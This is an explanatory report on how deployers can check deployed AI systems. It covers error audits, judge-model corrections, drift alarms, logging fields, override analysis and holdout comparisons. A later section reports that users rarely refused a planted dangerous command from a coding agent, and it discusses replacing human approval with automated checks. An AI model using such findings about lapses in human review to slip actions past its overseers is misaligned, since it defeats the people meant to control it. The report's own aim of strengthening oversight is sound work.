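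The benefits office could measure its reviewers' accuracy by having a panel of its best officers decide a few hundred of the same claims, with more time and evidence. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the original method for calculating the interval is known to perform poorly, so the office should use a modern one. If a panel is too expensive, the office can at least show how the result changes over a plausible range of sensitivities and specificities.

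### When the decision hides the outcome

Audits work for benefit claims because entitlement depends on law and evidence, so an officer can work out the right answer even after a claim is refused. Many other systems predict outcomes that the decision itself can prevent anyone from observing. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because past decisions determine which outcomes, or labels, can be observed.

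Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, grants 7,000 loans and sees 350 borrowers default. It knows that 5% of its approvals were mistakes, but not how many of the 3,000 applicants it refused would have repaid. The model's overall error rate could be as low as 3.5%, if all the refused applicants would have defaulted, or as high as 33.5%, if all of them would have repaid. Checking more of the approved loans would not narrow that range.

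Courts have the same problem with software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge keeps the defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Similarly, if nurses act on a hospital alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been a false alarm or it may have saved the patient's life.

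*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that the data alone don't determine a model's average error, so any estimate requires assumptions about the unseen cases. One common approach is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases that the lender accepted. That fails if the loan officers relied on something they never recorded, such as how an applicant behaved in an interview. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that an analyst can't adjust for such a factor. Ignoring the missing outcomes is worse, especially when the lender retrains its model on the same records. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which training only on accepted cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the right one.

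The most reliable remedy is to accept a few refused cases at random and see what happens. If the lender granted loans to 100 randomly chosen people from the refused group and 60 repaid, it would learn that it was turning away about 1,800 good borrowers. The other 40 would default, but the lender can limit its losses by keeping the loans small.

A hospital can't withhold treatment from patients to test a prediction, so it may have to rely on experts' judgment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of patients' neurological recovery. Experts judged what would probably have happened in cases where treatment decisions had made the outcome impossible to observe, and the evaluation treated those cases separately from the ones with known outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in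 *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing outcomes. Expert agreement is weaker evidence than an observed outcome, since experts who share a prejudice will also agree.

### Language models as judges

Checking all 40,000 claims by hand would take more than 13,000 hours a month. A language model could read them all at far lower cost and mark each decision right or wrong, but its own mistakes would make its raw score misleading. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its scores are too high for systems that are less than 75% accurate and too low for more accurate ones. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 levels of accuracy, intervals based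 on the raw scores almost never contained the true value, while intervals based on the Rogan-Gladen correction contained it about 95% of the time.

The correction requires people to check some cases to find out how accurate the judge is, so an office could reasonably ask why it shouldn't use those human checks alone as its audit. Lee and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. For the same number of human checks, none of the seven judge models they tried gave a more precise result than the human checks alone, though the strongest came close. On an easier test, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to improve on human checks alone.

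The judge must be more accurate when errors are rare. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if the benefits classifier is wrong 4% of the time, the judge would have to be right on about 97% of the correct decisions and about 97% of the incorrect ones for the correction to be worth using.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same human checks. It takes the judge's error rate for all 40,000 claims and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overstated errors in the human-checked sample. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and adjusts it only partly towards the judge's:

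estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all claims − judge's rate in the sample)

The best λ depends on how closely the judge's answers follow the human ones. Suppose people find errors in 4% of the 300 sampled claims, while the judge flags 8.7% of the sample and 8.4% of all claims. If the judge flags 90% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones, the best λ is about 0.42. The estimate is 4% + 0.42 × (8.4% − 8.7%), or about 3.9%. The margin of error falls from about 2.2 percentage points to 1.8.

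Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for how precise each method is. For this judge and a 4% error rate, they imply the following:

| Method | Number of plain human checks that 300 checks are worth |
|---|---|
| Judge with Rogan-Gladen correction | About 170 |
| Judge with basic PPI | About 230 |
| Human checks alone | 300 |
| Judge with PPI++ | About 470 |

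An office that picked the wrong method would therefore get a worse estimate than if it had not used the judge at all. Even PPI++ gains little from a weak judge. If the judge's sensitivity fell to 0.70 and its specificity to 0.90, using it with the 300 checks would give an estimate only about as precise as 340 checks without it.

A judge's accuracy can also change with the system it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures this accuracy with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On biology questions, the judge model Mistral Large scored 0.38 when marking one model's answers and only 0.09 when marking another's. If one model's calibration is used to correct both models' scores, the less accurate model can come out ahead, as it did with high confidence in one of Fiedler's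 tests. The benefits office should therefore check the judge against a new human-labelled sample whenever the vendor updates the classifier.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works if the human-checked cases come from a period with a different error rate, as long as the judge behaves the same way in both periods. PPI becomes biased in that situation. But the office can avoid the problem by drawing its 300 claims at random from the month it wants to measure, and PPI++ is then the better choice.

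### Estimates from the model's own confidence

Some methods estimate accuracy without new human checks. One averages the confidence scores that many classifiers attach to their answers. If the scores are well calibrated, answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and an average confidence of 96% implies an error rate of 4%. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes another method, Average Threshold Confidence, which uses old cases with known answers to find a cut-off score. The share of new cases that score above the cut-off is the estimated accuracy.

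A related approach adjusts for changes in the mix of cases. Suppose the classifier was once wrong on 2% of claims from employees and 8% of claims from self-employed people, and self-employed people have since grown from 20% of claimants to 50%. Reweighting the old results raises the estimated error rate from 3.2% to 5%. This works only if the error rate within each group has not changed. If a new law has changed how officers must count self-employed income, and the classifier is now wrong on 20% of those claims, the true rate is 11% but the estimate stays at 5%. Most of these methods assume that the link between the inputs and the right answer has not changed, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

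A deployer with no monitoring has no old cases with known answers, so it must run an audit before it can use these methods at all. They are more useful afterwards, as a low-effort check between audits. Even *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which introduces a tool of this kind called MOVAL, presents it only as a complement to standard validation.

### What drift alarms can and can't detect

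Vendors often sell drift detection as monitoring. The software compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm if they differ. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that deployers should test separately whether the data have changed and whether the model has become less accurate. Measuring accuracy requires the correct answers for recent cases. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

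An alarm can easily go off when nothing is wrong. With 40,000 claims in each of two months, a rise from 20% to 21% in the share of claimants under 30 would be statistically significant on the commonly used Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, even if the classifier handles young claimants well. An office that watches dozens of inputs this way will get alarms nearly every month, and its staff will soon learn to ignore them.

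An alarm that monitors only inputs can stay silent while errors increase. If the law on self-employed income changes but the same people keep applying with the same incomes, the inputs look the same as before and the alarm won't go off, however many decisions are now wrong. Researchers call this kind of change concept drift, and detecting it directly requires correct answers to recent cases.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing either whether accuracy has fallen from its pre-deployment level by more than a set margin or whether it is now below a fixed standard. The benefits office has no pre-deployment figure, so it can use only the second test. Passing that test would not show that the classifier meets the standard. If the standard is a 5% error rate and the office raises an alarm only on strong evidence of a breach, a classifier that is wrong 7% of the time would pass a 300-claim audit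 more than half the time. A safer test would require the top of the interval to fall below the standard. The 300-claim result would fail that test because its upper end is 6.9%.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* is a position paper with no new measurements, and it covers only predictive models. But its requirement that monitoring use true answers applies equally to chatbots, because an update may make a chatbot's replies worse even if users keep asking the same questions.

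Newer methods aim to use human checks more efficiently. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true answers with many machine-made ones, and raise an alarm only when the estimated harm exceeds a set tolerance. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring* requests human answers when its estimate becomes too uncertain. The benefits office can do something similar without special software by checking another 100 claims from the group that changed whenever a drift alarm goes off. It should still draw its regular random sample in months with no alarm, because a drift alarm can't detect problems that leave the inputs unchanged.

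## What should be recorded from now on, and what do overrides show?

An audit sample gives the benefits office an error rate for its classifier, but it doesn't show whether officers normally catch the errors or which software update introduced them. To find that out, the office needs an automatic record of every use, made at the time. Nine fields are enough for most systems, and five of them require no effort from officers.

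### The minimum record

| Field | Question it helps to answer | When to install it |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Which appeal, payment or complaint belongs to this output? | First |
| Time | When did a problem begin? | First |
| System version | Did an update cause it? | First |
| Output | What did the system propose before anyone changed it? | First |
| Final decision | Did a person override the system? | First |
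| What the person saw | Did the officer see the output before deciding, and what else was on the screen? | Second |
| Input, or a pointer to it | Did the system work from the right facts? | Second |
| Reason for any change | Was the system wrong, or did new evidence arrive? | Third |
| Later outcome | Did the decision turn out to be right? | Third |

An office with little money should start with the five fields marked "first". For 40,000 claims a month, they would take up about 10 megabytes. The original output usually can't be recovered if nobody saves it. Outcomes such as appeals and repayments can wait, because an analyst can use the case identifier to add them months afterwards.

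The record includes an input field because a system can receive different facts from those in the case file. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to score calls to its child-welfare hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a fault that sent the model zeros in place of some correct values. Anyone who checked a family's records later would have found the correct values. The researchers could recalculate the scores that workers should have seen but could not reproduce the faulty ones, so they relied on saved copies of what had appeared on the screen. A pointer to the input is therefore useful only if it leads to a dated copy of what the system received.

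A deployer needs no new software to record what a person saw, and could start tomorrow. In the child-protection field experiment *Better Together?* (2025), workers were told to check an algorithm's risk score and write down "Tool" and the score, or "No Score" if there was none. They were free to ignore the instruction, so notes like these will have gaps.

Recording a reason for each override takes little staff time: at 400 overrides a month and 30 seconds each, the total is just over three hours. The bigger risk is that the extra step discourages officers from overriding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If accepting a refusal takes one click and overriding it requires filling in a form, the office will miss some disagreements and some claimants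 will lose money. Officers should be able to choose a reason from a short list, such as wrong facts, wrong rule, new evidence or different judgement. The office could also ask for a reason for a random share of acceptances, so that agreeing is not always easier.

Case software can usually record when an officer opened a file and when they decided the claim. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how long reviewers spend, how often they reject, and their reasons. If officers open only one refused file in four, the office will be able to see this from the two times within a day. The office should look at approvals and refusals separately. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Meaningful human involvement* that a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's application carefully but reject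 another with one click because of a low automated score.

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, part of a government standard, requires agencies to monitor how people and AI work together, including by analysing usage metrics for points where staff struggle. Counting users requires one more field, a code for each member of staff. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of a chatbot for benefits caseworkers tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Such a decline needs interpretation, since caseworkers might stop using a tool because it is unreliable or because they have already learned the answers they needed from it.

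### Extra fields for chat tools and agents

A chat tool's answer depends on what the user typed, so the record should include the full prompt and any documents the tool used. It should also include the draft and the text that staff finally used. Editing a draft is a kind of override, but counting edits alone is misleading. A clinician may change a greeting out of taste and a dose because it was wrong, so someone has to read a sample of the edits.

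Text written by AI also needs a label, which the notes at Veterans Affairs lacked. The software should add the label when a user copies the text into a record. It should store the label in a separate searchable field, because users will delete a line at the bottom of a note. "AI-drafted" is enough, even if the user then rewrites half the note.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, and it may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result. Suppose the benefits office had an agent that looked up a claimant's earnings, calculated their entitlement and drafted a letter. If it looked up the wrong employer in its third step, the letter could still read perfectly well. For each step, the office would need to record:

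- the tool the agent called, what it sent and what came back
- whether the step needed permission, and who or what gave it
- a task number that connects the step to all the others

*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trace arranges such steps in a tree, so an analyst can follow a mistake back to its source. It recommends OpenTelemetry, a shared standard for naming the fields, because different agent frameworks record the same events in different ways. Most of the paper's authors work for the company that sells Traccia, so a buyer should be sceptical of their case for a single governance platform, but the argument for shared field names holds whichever product a deployer buys.

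The deployer has to assign the task number itself, because otherwise probably nobody can reconstruct the task later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from its business customers into one session.

### Adding a record without rebuilding the system

A deployer can add a record in four places, usually without touching the model:

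| Place | What it captures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The interface, for example a form or button beside the output | What the person saw, whether they accepted it, and why not | Use of the system through any other screen |
| A gateway, meaning a service that passes every request to the model and every answer back | Prompts, outputs, times and versions | What staff did with the answer, and use through personal accounts |
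| The case-management software | Outputs that enter a case, and the final decision | Prompts, and outputs that staff never saved |
| The vendor's own logs | Inputs, outputs and versions as the system processed them | Final decisions and later outcomes |

The case-management software is the best place for the benefits office to start. A developer can add a database rule that copies each classifier output to a separate table as it arrives. Officers can still overwrite the original field, but the copy doesn't change, and the claim number links it to the final decision. A firm whose staff use a chatbot would do better to record its use through a gateway, since most of the work never enters a case file. A hospital probably needs to change the interface to distinguish alerts that nobody saw from alerts that a nurse saw and dismissed, because these are different problems.

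The office should test the log as soon as it is running by entering a few invented claims, overriding some of the classifier's decisions on them, and checking that the right entries appear. After that, it can compare the number of log entries with the number of decisions each day. If the classifier decided about 1,900 claims and the log has 1,400 entries, the log is missing some decisions.

### When the vendor holds the data

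Some vendors keep all the logs on their own servers and show the customer only a summary screen. The deployer should ask for an export now, since the vendor may already offer one that nobody has switched on. It will have more leverage when the contract is due for renewal, and can then demand:

- a regular export of the full log, in a format that other software can read
- a version label on every output, and notice before each update
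- the right to decide how long the vendor keeps logs, and to have data deleted on request
- continued access to old versions
- access for auditors and overseers
- a ban on using the deployer's data to improve the vendor's other products

*Statement 38* supports two of these demands. The Digital Transformation Agency's advice on preventing data loss includes a ban on reuse by the supplier and complete deletion by authorised users.

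The office needs the system's inputs, outputs and version number, not the model's code or weights. A vendor may object that its logs would reveal trade secrets, but these three items reveal very little. A request for payment is more reasonable, because storage and support cost the vendor money. Small deployers often have to accept a large vendor's standard contract, so their best option is to keep their own record with a gateway or in their case software.

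Even a helpful vendor can supply only part of the record. Anthropic points out that it can't see whether people in a customer's organisation check the output of an agent that appears to work alone.

### The objection from privacy and staff surveillance

Detailed logs create a second store of claimants' health and income details, which someone could steal or misuse. They also let managers see how many seconds each officer spent on each file. An officer who expects to be ranked by speed will approve cases faster, and one who expects trouble for an unusual override rate will aim for the average. In either case, logging would make the reviews worse, and the decline would not be visible in the log.

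Some of this conflict is unavoidable. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO's position at the time was that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. It also said organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed the cases, which organisations can't do without looking at individuals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends that overriding the system should not harm reviewers' careers in workplaces that measure throughput.

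Sampling reduces the amount of sensitive material the office stores. The office could keep the basic fields for every claim but save full inputs and prompts for only 5%, or 2,000 claims a month. A claimant who appeals probably won't be in the sample, so the office still needs pointers to dated copies in the original case files.

Aggregation means reporting figures for groups instead of individuals. Anthropic used its Claude model to sort millions of interactions into categories, and excluded clusters that contained too few customers or actions. Its researchers could not read the underlying data. This protected users, but it meant the researchers could not check many of the classifications by hand. At the benefits office, a team average could hide one officer who approves everything. A sensible compromise is to let auditors see individual records under code numbers. Managers would see only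 team figures unless the auditors found that claimants were being harmed.

The office can also delete sensitive content early. It might keep full prompts and inputs for six months, or until any appeal or audit is over, and the basic fields for several years. Deleting everything after six months would be a mistake, because people often discover an error much later, as many did in Michigan.

The level of detail in the records should depend on the risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, published a checklist on human oversight in May 2026. The EDPS (2026) wants formal, robust processes where automated decisions could seriously affect people's rights, and accepts lighter ones elsewhere. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist covers logs, performance indicators, appeals and operators' authority to override the system. For a meeting summariser,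 usage counts and a small sample of summaries would be plenty.

### Why an override rate is ambiguous

Suppose the log shows that officers override 5% of the classifier's refusals. The classifier may be accurate, or officers may be deferring to it without reading the files. A rate of 30% is also ambiguous, because the classifier may be poor or officers may distrust a good one.

An audited error rate narrows the possibilities. If 10% of refusals are wrong and officers override only 5%, they must be missing at least half of the errors, even if every override is justified. To learn more, the office has to compare overrides with the right answers case by case. In this invented example, auditors decide 400 refusals from each of two teams without seeing what the classifier or the officer decided:

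| | Classifier was right to refuse | Classifier was wrong to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Team A let the refusal stand | 358 | 22 |
| Team A overrode it | 2 | 18 |
| Team B let the refusal stand | 344 | 36 |
| Team B overrode it | 16 | 4 |

Each team overrode 20 refusals, or 5%. Team A caught 18 of the 40 errors and made two new ones, so wrong decisions fell from 40 to 24. Team B caught four errors and made 16 new ones, so wrong decisions rose to 52. Team B would have made fewer wrong decisions by accepting every refusal. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the share of errors caught is about 31% to 60% for Team A and 4% to 23% for Team B.

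The results should report the two kinds of mistake separately, because Team B's 16 bad overrides cost the office money, while its 36 missed errors cost families their income. Overrides are also rare enough that they should be sampled separately, so the office could audit 150 overrides and 150 accepted refusals each month.

### Do people catch the system's mistakes?

The Allegheny County fault was an early test outside the laboratory. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 referrals from before and after the county introduced its tool in August 2016. The tool gave each call a score from 1 to 20. It also marked a call for mandatory investigation if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

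Workers sent 66% of the marked calls for investigation. They sent 57% of those marked only because of the fault, so they were more willing to override the label when it was wrong. They were also good at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score the fault had lowered and about 30% of the rest. The results mostly supported their decisions, since more than half of the investigated calls with lowered scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in that range.

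This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, and even the correct scores were only predictions. Workers knew what the caller had said, had access to the original records, and had done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well. The benefits office should check this, since officers who joined in the past 18 months may never have decided a claim unaided.

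In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in an American city who could overrule an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. The judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Ninety percent of them performed worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information it lacked, such as whether a defendant had a drug problem. The weaker judges released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent felony.

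The hotline workers could see correct information that the model had not received. Most of the judges had no comparable advantage, or failed to use it. Overrides are probably most valuable when staff have relevant information that the system lacks, which is a good reason to record why they changed a decision.

Recent experiments suggest that people find it hard to tell good chatbot advice from bad. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers, whose work is close to that of the benefits office, questions about US food assistance. On questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot answered 38% correctly. Correct suggestions raised this to 73%, and wrong ones cut it to about 19%. On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%.

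The caseworkers reported following the chatbot about 70% of the time, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with its accuracy, which ranged from 53% to 100%. Their impressions of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy. A manager who saw an override rate of about 30% therefore could not have inferred how accurate the chatbot was. The test used multiple-choice questions, and these caseworkers advise applicants but don't decide claims.

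Feedback seems to help people learn when to follow an AI system. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that information, they followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Officers who never hear what happened to their cases are in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback, so the office should send them the appeal and audit results for their decisions.

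Other researchers have found much less deference:

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), with 1,592 members of the public and a group of West Point military cadets | The public switched to wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets in 3.9%; both groups more often rejected correct advice |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), with medical experts making 560 AI-supported assessments of tissue samples | Experts reversed 67 judgements after seeing the AI's advice, 29 of them rightly and 38 wrongly |
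| A study by Dratsch and colleagues of 27 radiologists, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Wrong suggestions cut very experienced readers' accuracy from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' from 80% to 20% |

When people saw the AI's answer may explain much of the difference. The public, the cadets and the tissue experts all gave their own answer first, while the radiologists had the AI's suggestion as they read the scan. That supports having officers decide some claims before they see the classifier's answer. If the log records both their first and final answers, the office can count how often officers switched to a right answer after seeing the classifier's, and how often they switched to a wrong one.

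Training offers limited protection against automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those given unmodified advice. In a follow-up with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, accuracy ratings beside each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

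Most of these results come from artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds throughout research on human oversight. These results give a deployer good reason to doubt that its human check works, but they can't replace measuring how its own staff perform.

### Approvals and interruptions of coding agents

The largest body of data from real work concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which originally asked users to approve each action by default. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

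Anthropic interpreted this as people switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic also noted that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. Users interrupted for different reasons, too. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Nobody can tell whether users interrupted at the right moments without knowing which actions were mistakes.

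Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Like a low override rate, the 97% doesn't show whether users are checking the requests, since most are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

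The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files because they were working in a test environment. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests wear people down, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting attacks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a smaller study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

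The benefits office can run its own version of the planted-command test. Each month it could add 50 invented claims with wrong refusals to officers' queues and count how many of the refusals officers overturn. Officers should know about the test but not which claims are invented, and the results should guide training instead of discipline. The invented claims must look ordinary, and the software must remove them before any letter or payment goes out.

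## How can one tell whether the system improves on what it replaced?

Audits and override logs might show how often the benefits office's classifier is wrong, say on 4% of claims, and which teams catch its mistakes. They don't show whether claimants are better off than when officers decided every claim, because the officers may have got 2% wrong or 6%. To find out, the office has to compare the classifier's decisions with those officers would make, which it can still do long after launch.

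### Accuracy and benefit are different things

Researchers at Yale tested a pop-up alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, on 6,030 patients at six hospitals. Every patient had the condition, so the alert was never a false alarm. The researchers switched the alert off for half of the patients. Doctors who saw it ordered somewhat more tests, according to Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021). But *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, the paper on the trial, reports no overall benefit to patients.

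Generative AI can disappoint in the same way. A trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics randomly assigned clinicians to use a record system with or without an AI tool that suggested diagnoses and treatments. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved notes and treatment plans, as judged by experts who didn't know which clinicians had used it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, not a significant difference. Many patients probably had illnesses that would have cleared up anyway. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients, so a small deployer learns very little from finding no effect on rare outcomes.

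Conversely, an inaccurate system can help if the old process was worse. Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that predicts which patients will soon deteriorate. When Stanford Hospital tested it, only about one in five flagged patients deteriorated, and the score missed about four in five of the patients who did. Yet a later study, described below, found that Stanford's alert probably helped. The study's senior author, Ron Li, said in Medical Xpress' *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration to boost patient care* (2024) that "the algorithm doesn't have to be perfect for it to be effective".

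The answer also depends on which alternative the system is compared with. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* evaluated several scores across 362,926 patient encounters, and the Epic index did worse than NEWS, a simple score that staff can calculate without a computer. An alert based on the Epic index could therefore be better than no alert but worse than one based on NEWS.

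### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The obvious test is to compare results from before launch with results now. The benefits office has no measurements from before launch, but it could estimate the old error rate by re-deciding a sample of old claims.

Even a good baseline can mislead if the outcome was already changing before launch. Suppose successful appeals rose by 5 a month for two years before launch, from 200 to 315, and kept rising at the same rate for the next 18 months. The monthly average would be 257.5 before launch and 362.5 afterwards, so someone comparing only the averages would wrongly attribute a 41% increase to the classifier.

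New systems are also often credited with improvements they didn't cause. Managers often buy a system after an unusually bad few months, and results after a bad spell tend to improve whatever anyone does, an effect called regression to the mean. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists this effect among the weaknesses of many studies of hospital prediction tools, along with existing trends and other changes that happen at the same time.

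An interrupted time series handles existing trends better. The analyst takes the same measurement for many months before and after launch, estimates the earlier trend, and checks whether its level or slope changed at launch. In the appeals example neither changed, so there is no sign that the classifier had an effect. The office could do this with figures it already keeps, such as appeals, complaints and waiting times.

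This method still can't separate the classifier's effect from that of anything else that changed in the same month, such as a new benefits law. It helps to add a second series from cases the classifier doesn't handle, such as appeals about a different benefit. If both series jump at the same time, the classifier probably isn't the cause.

### Five comparisons that work after launch

| Method | What it compares | Main assumption | Data it needs |
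|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | Cases handled with the system, and random cases handled without it | The two groups don't affect each other | Outcomes or correct answers for both groups |
| Staged withdrawal | Offices where the system is off, and offices where it is still on, in a random order | Staff adjust quickly, and one office's results don't affect another's | Outcomes for each office, week by week |
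| Threshold comparison | Cases just above and just below the score that triggers an action | Nothing else changes at that score, and nobody manipulates it | Scores, actions and outcomes |
| Interrupted time series | Results after launch, and the continuation of the earlier trend | The trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at launch | The same measure for many months before and after |
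| Unaided sample | The system's answers and people's answers on the same cases | People work as they would if the system were gone | Correct answers, at least where the two disagree |

In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) review methods for evaluating hospital AI that is already in use. They prefer randomisation where it is ethical and affordable, and suggest threshold comparisons, time series and staggered introductions where it isn't.

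### Holdouts and unaided decisions

A holdout is the most trustworthy test because the cases that go without the system are chosen purely at random. Online firms often keep a group of users who never receive new features, as *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a related test of whether a generative assistant helped Alibaba's customer service agents. For the first four weeks, nobody had the assistant, which provided a baseline. For the next four weeks, 2,895 randomly chosen agents out of 5,940 new ones had it. Alibaba gave it to everyone the day after the test ended, so the random assignment delayed the full launch by only four weeks.

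The benefits office could send 1,000 random claims a month to officers who decide them without seeing the classifier's answer, while the classifier runs in the background on the same claims. A panel would then need to examine only the claims where the officers and the classifier disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those claims don't affect the difference between their error rates.

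Suppose the officers and the classifier disagree on 80 claims, and the panel finds that the officers were wrong on 50 and the classifier on 30. The officers' error rate is 2 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 3.7 points. This shows which is more accurate, but doesn't give the error rate of either one. As in the audits, the panel should count wrongful refusals separately, since claimants may still be better off with the officers if most of the officers' mistakes are overpayments.

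A small holdout is a poor test of whether the classifier speeds up decisions. The officers have time for these 1,000 claims only because the classifier decides most of the others, so waits in the holdout would be far shorter than if the office stopped using the classifier.

If the office doesn't want the officers' unaided answers to take effect, it can have them decide copies of the files. This is safer, but officers may take less care when nothing depends on the answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that staff without the tool can also distort a comparison if they borrow it from colleagues, become discouraged or work harder to compete with it. The officers are also out of practice, so they should decide some claims unaided before the test starts. Otherwise the office will underestimate how well they can work without the system.

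The research organisation METR (2026) found it harder to test AI coding tools that programmers already used every day. It recruited 57 experienced developers and randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. Many developers didn't want to work without it, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

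METR's earlier study, from the first half of 2025, found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. In METR's newer study, developers who had also taken part in the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the new data unreliable because they probably left out the tasks and people that AI helped most.

The benefits office can avoid much of this because claims arrive in a queue and officers don't choose them. A firm testing a chatbot that staff already like should draw tasks from a complete list, so that staff don't choose them, and keep the test short.

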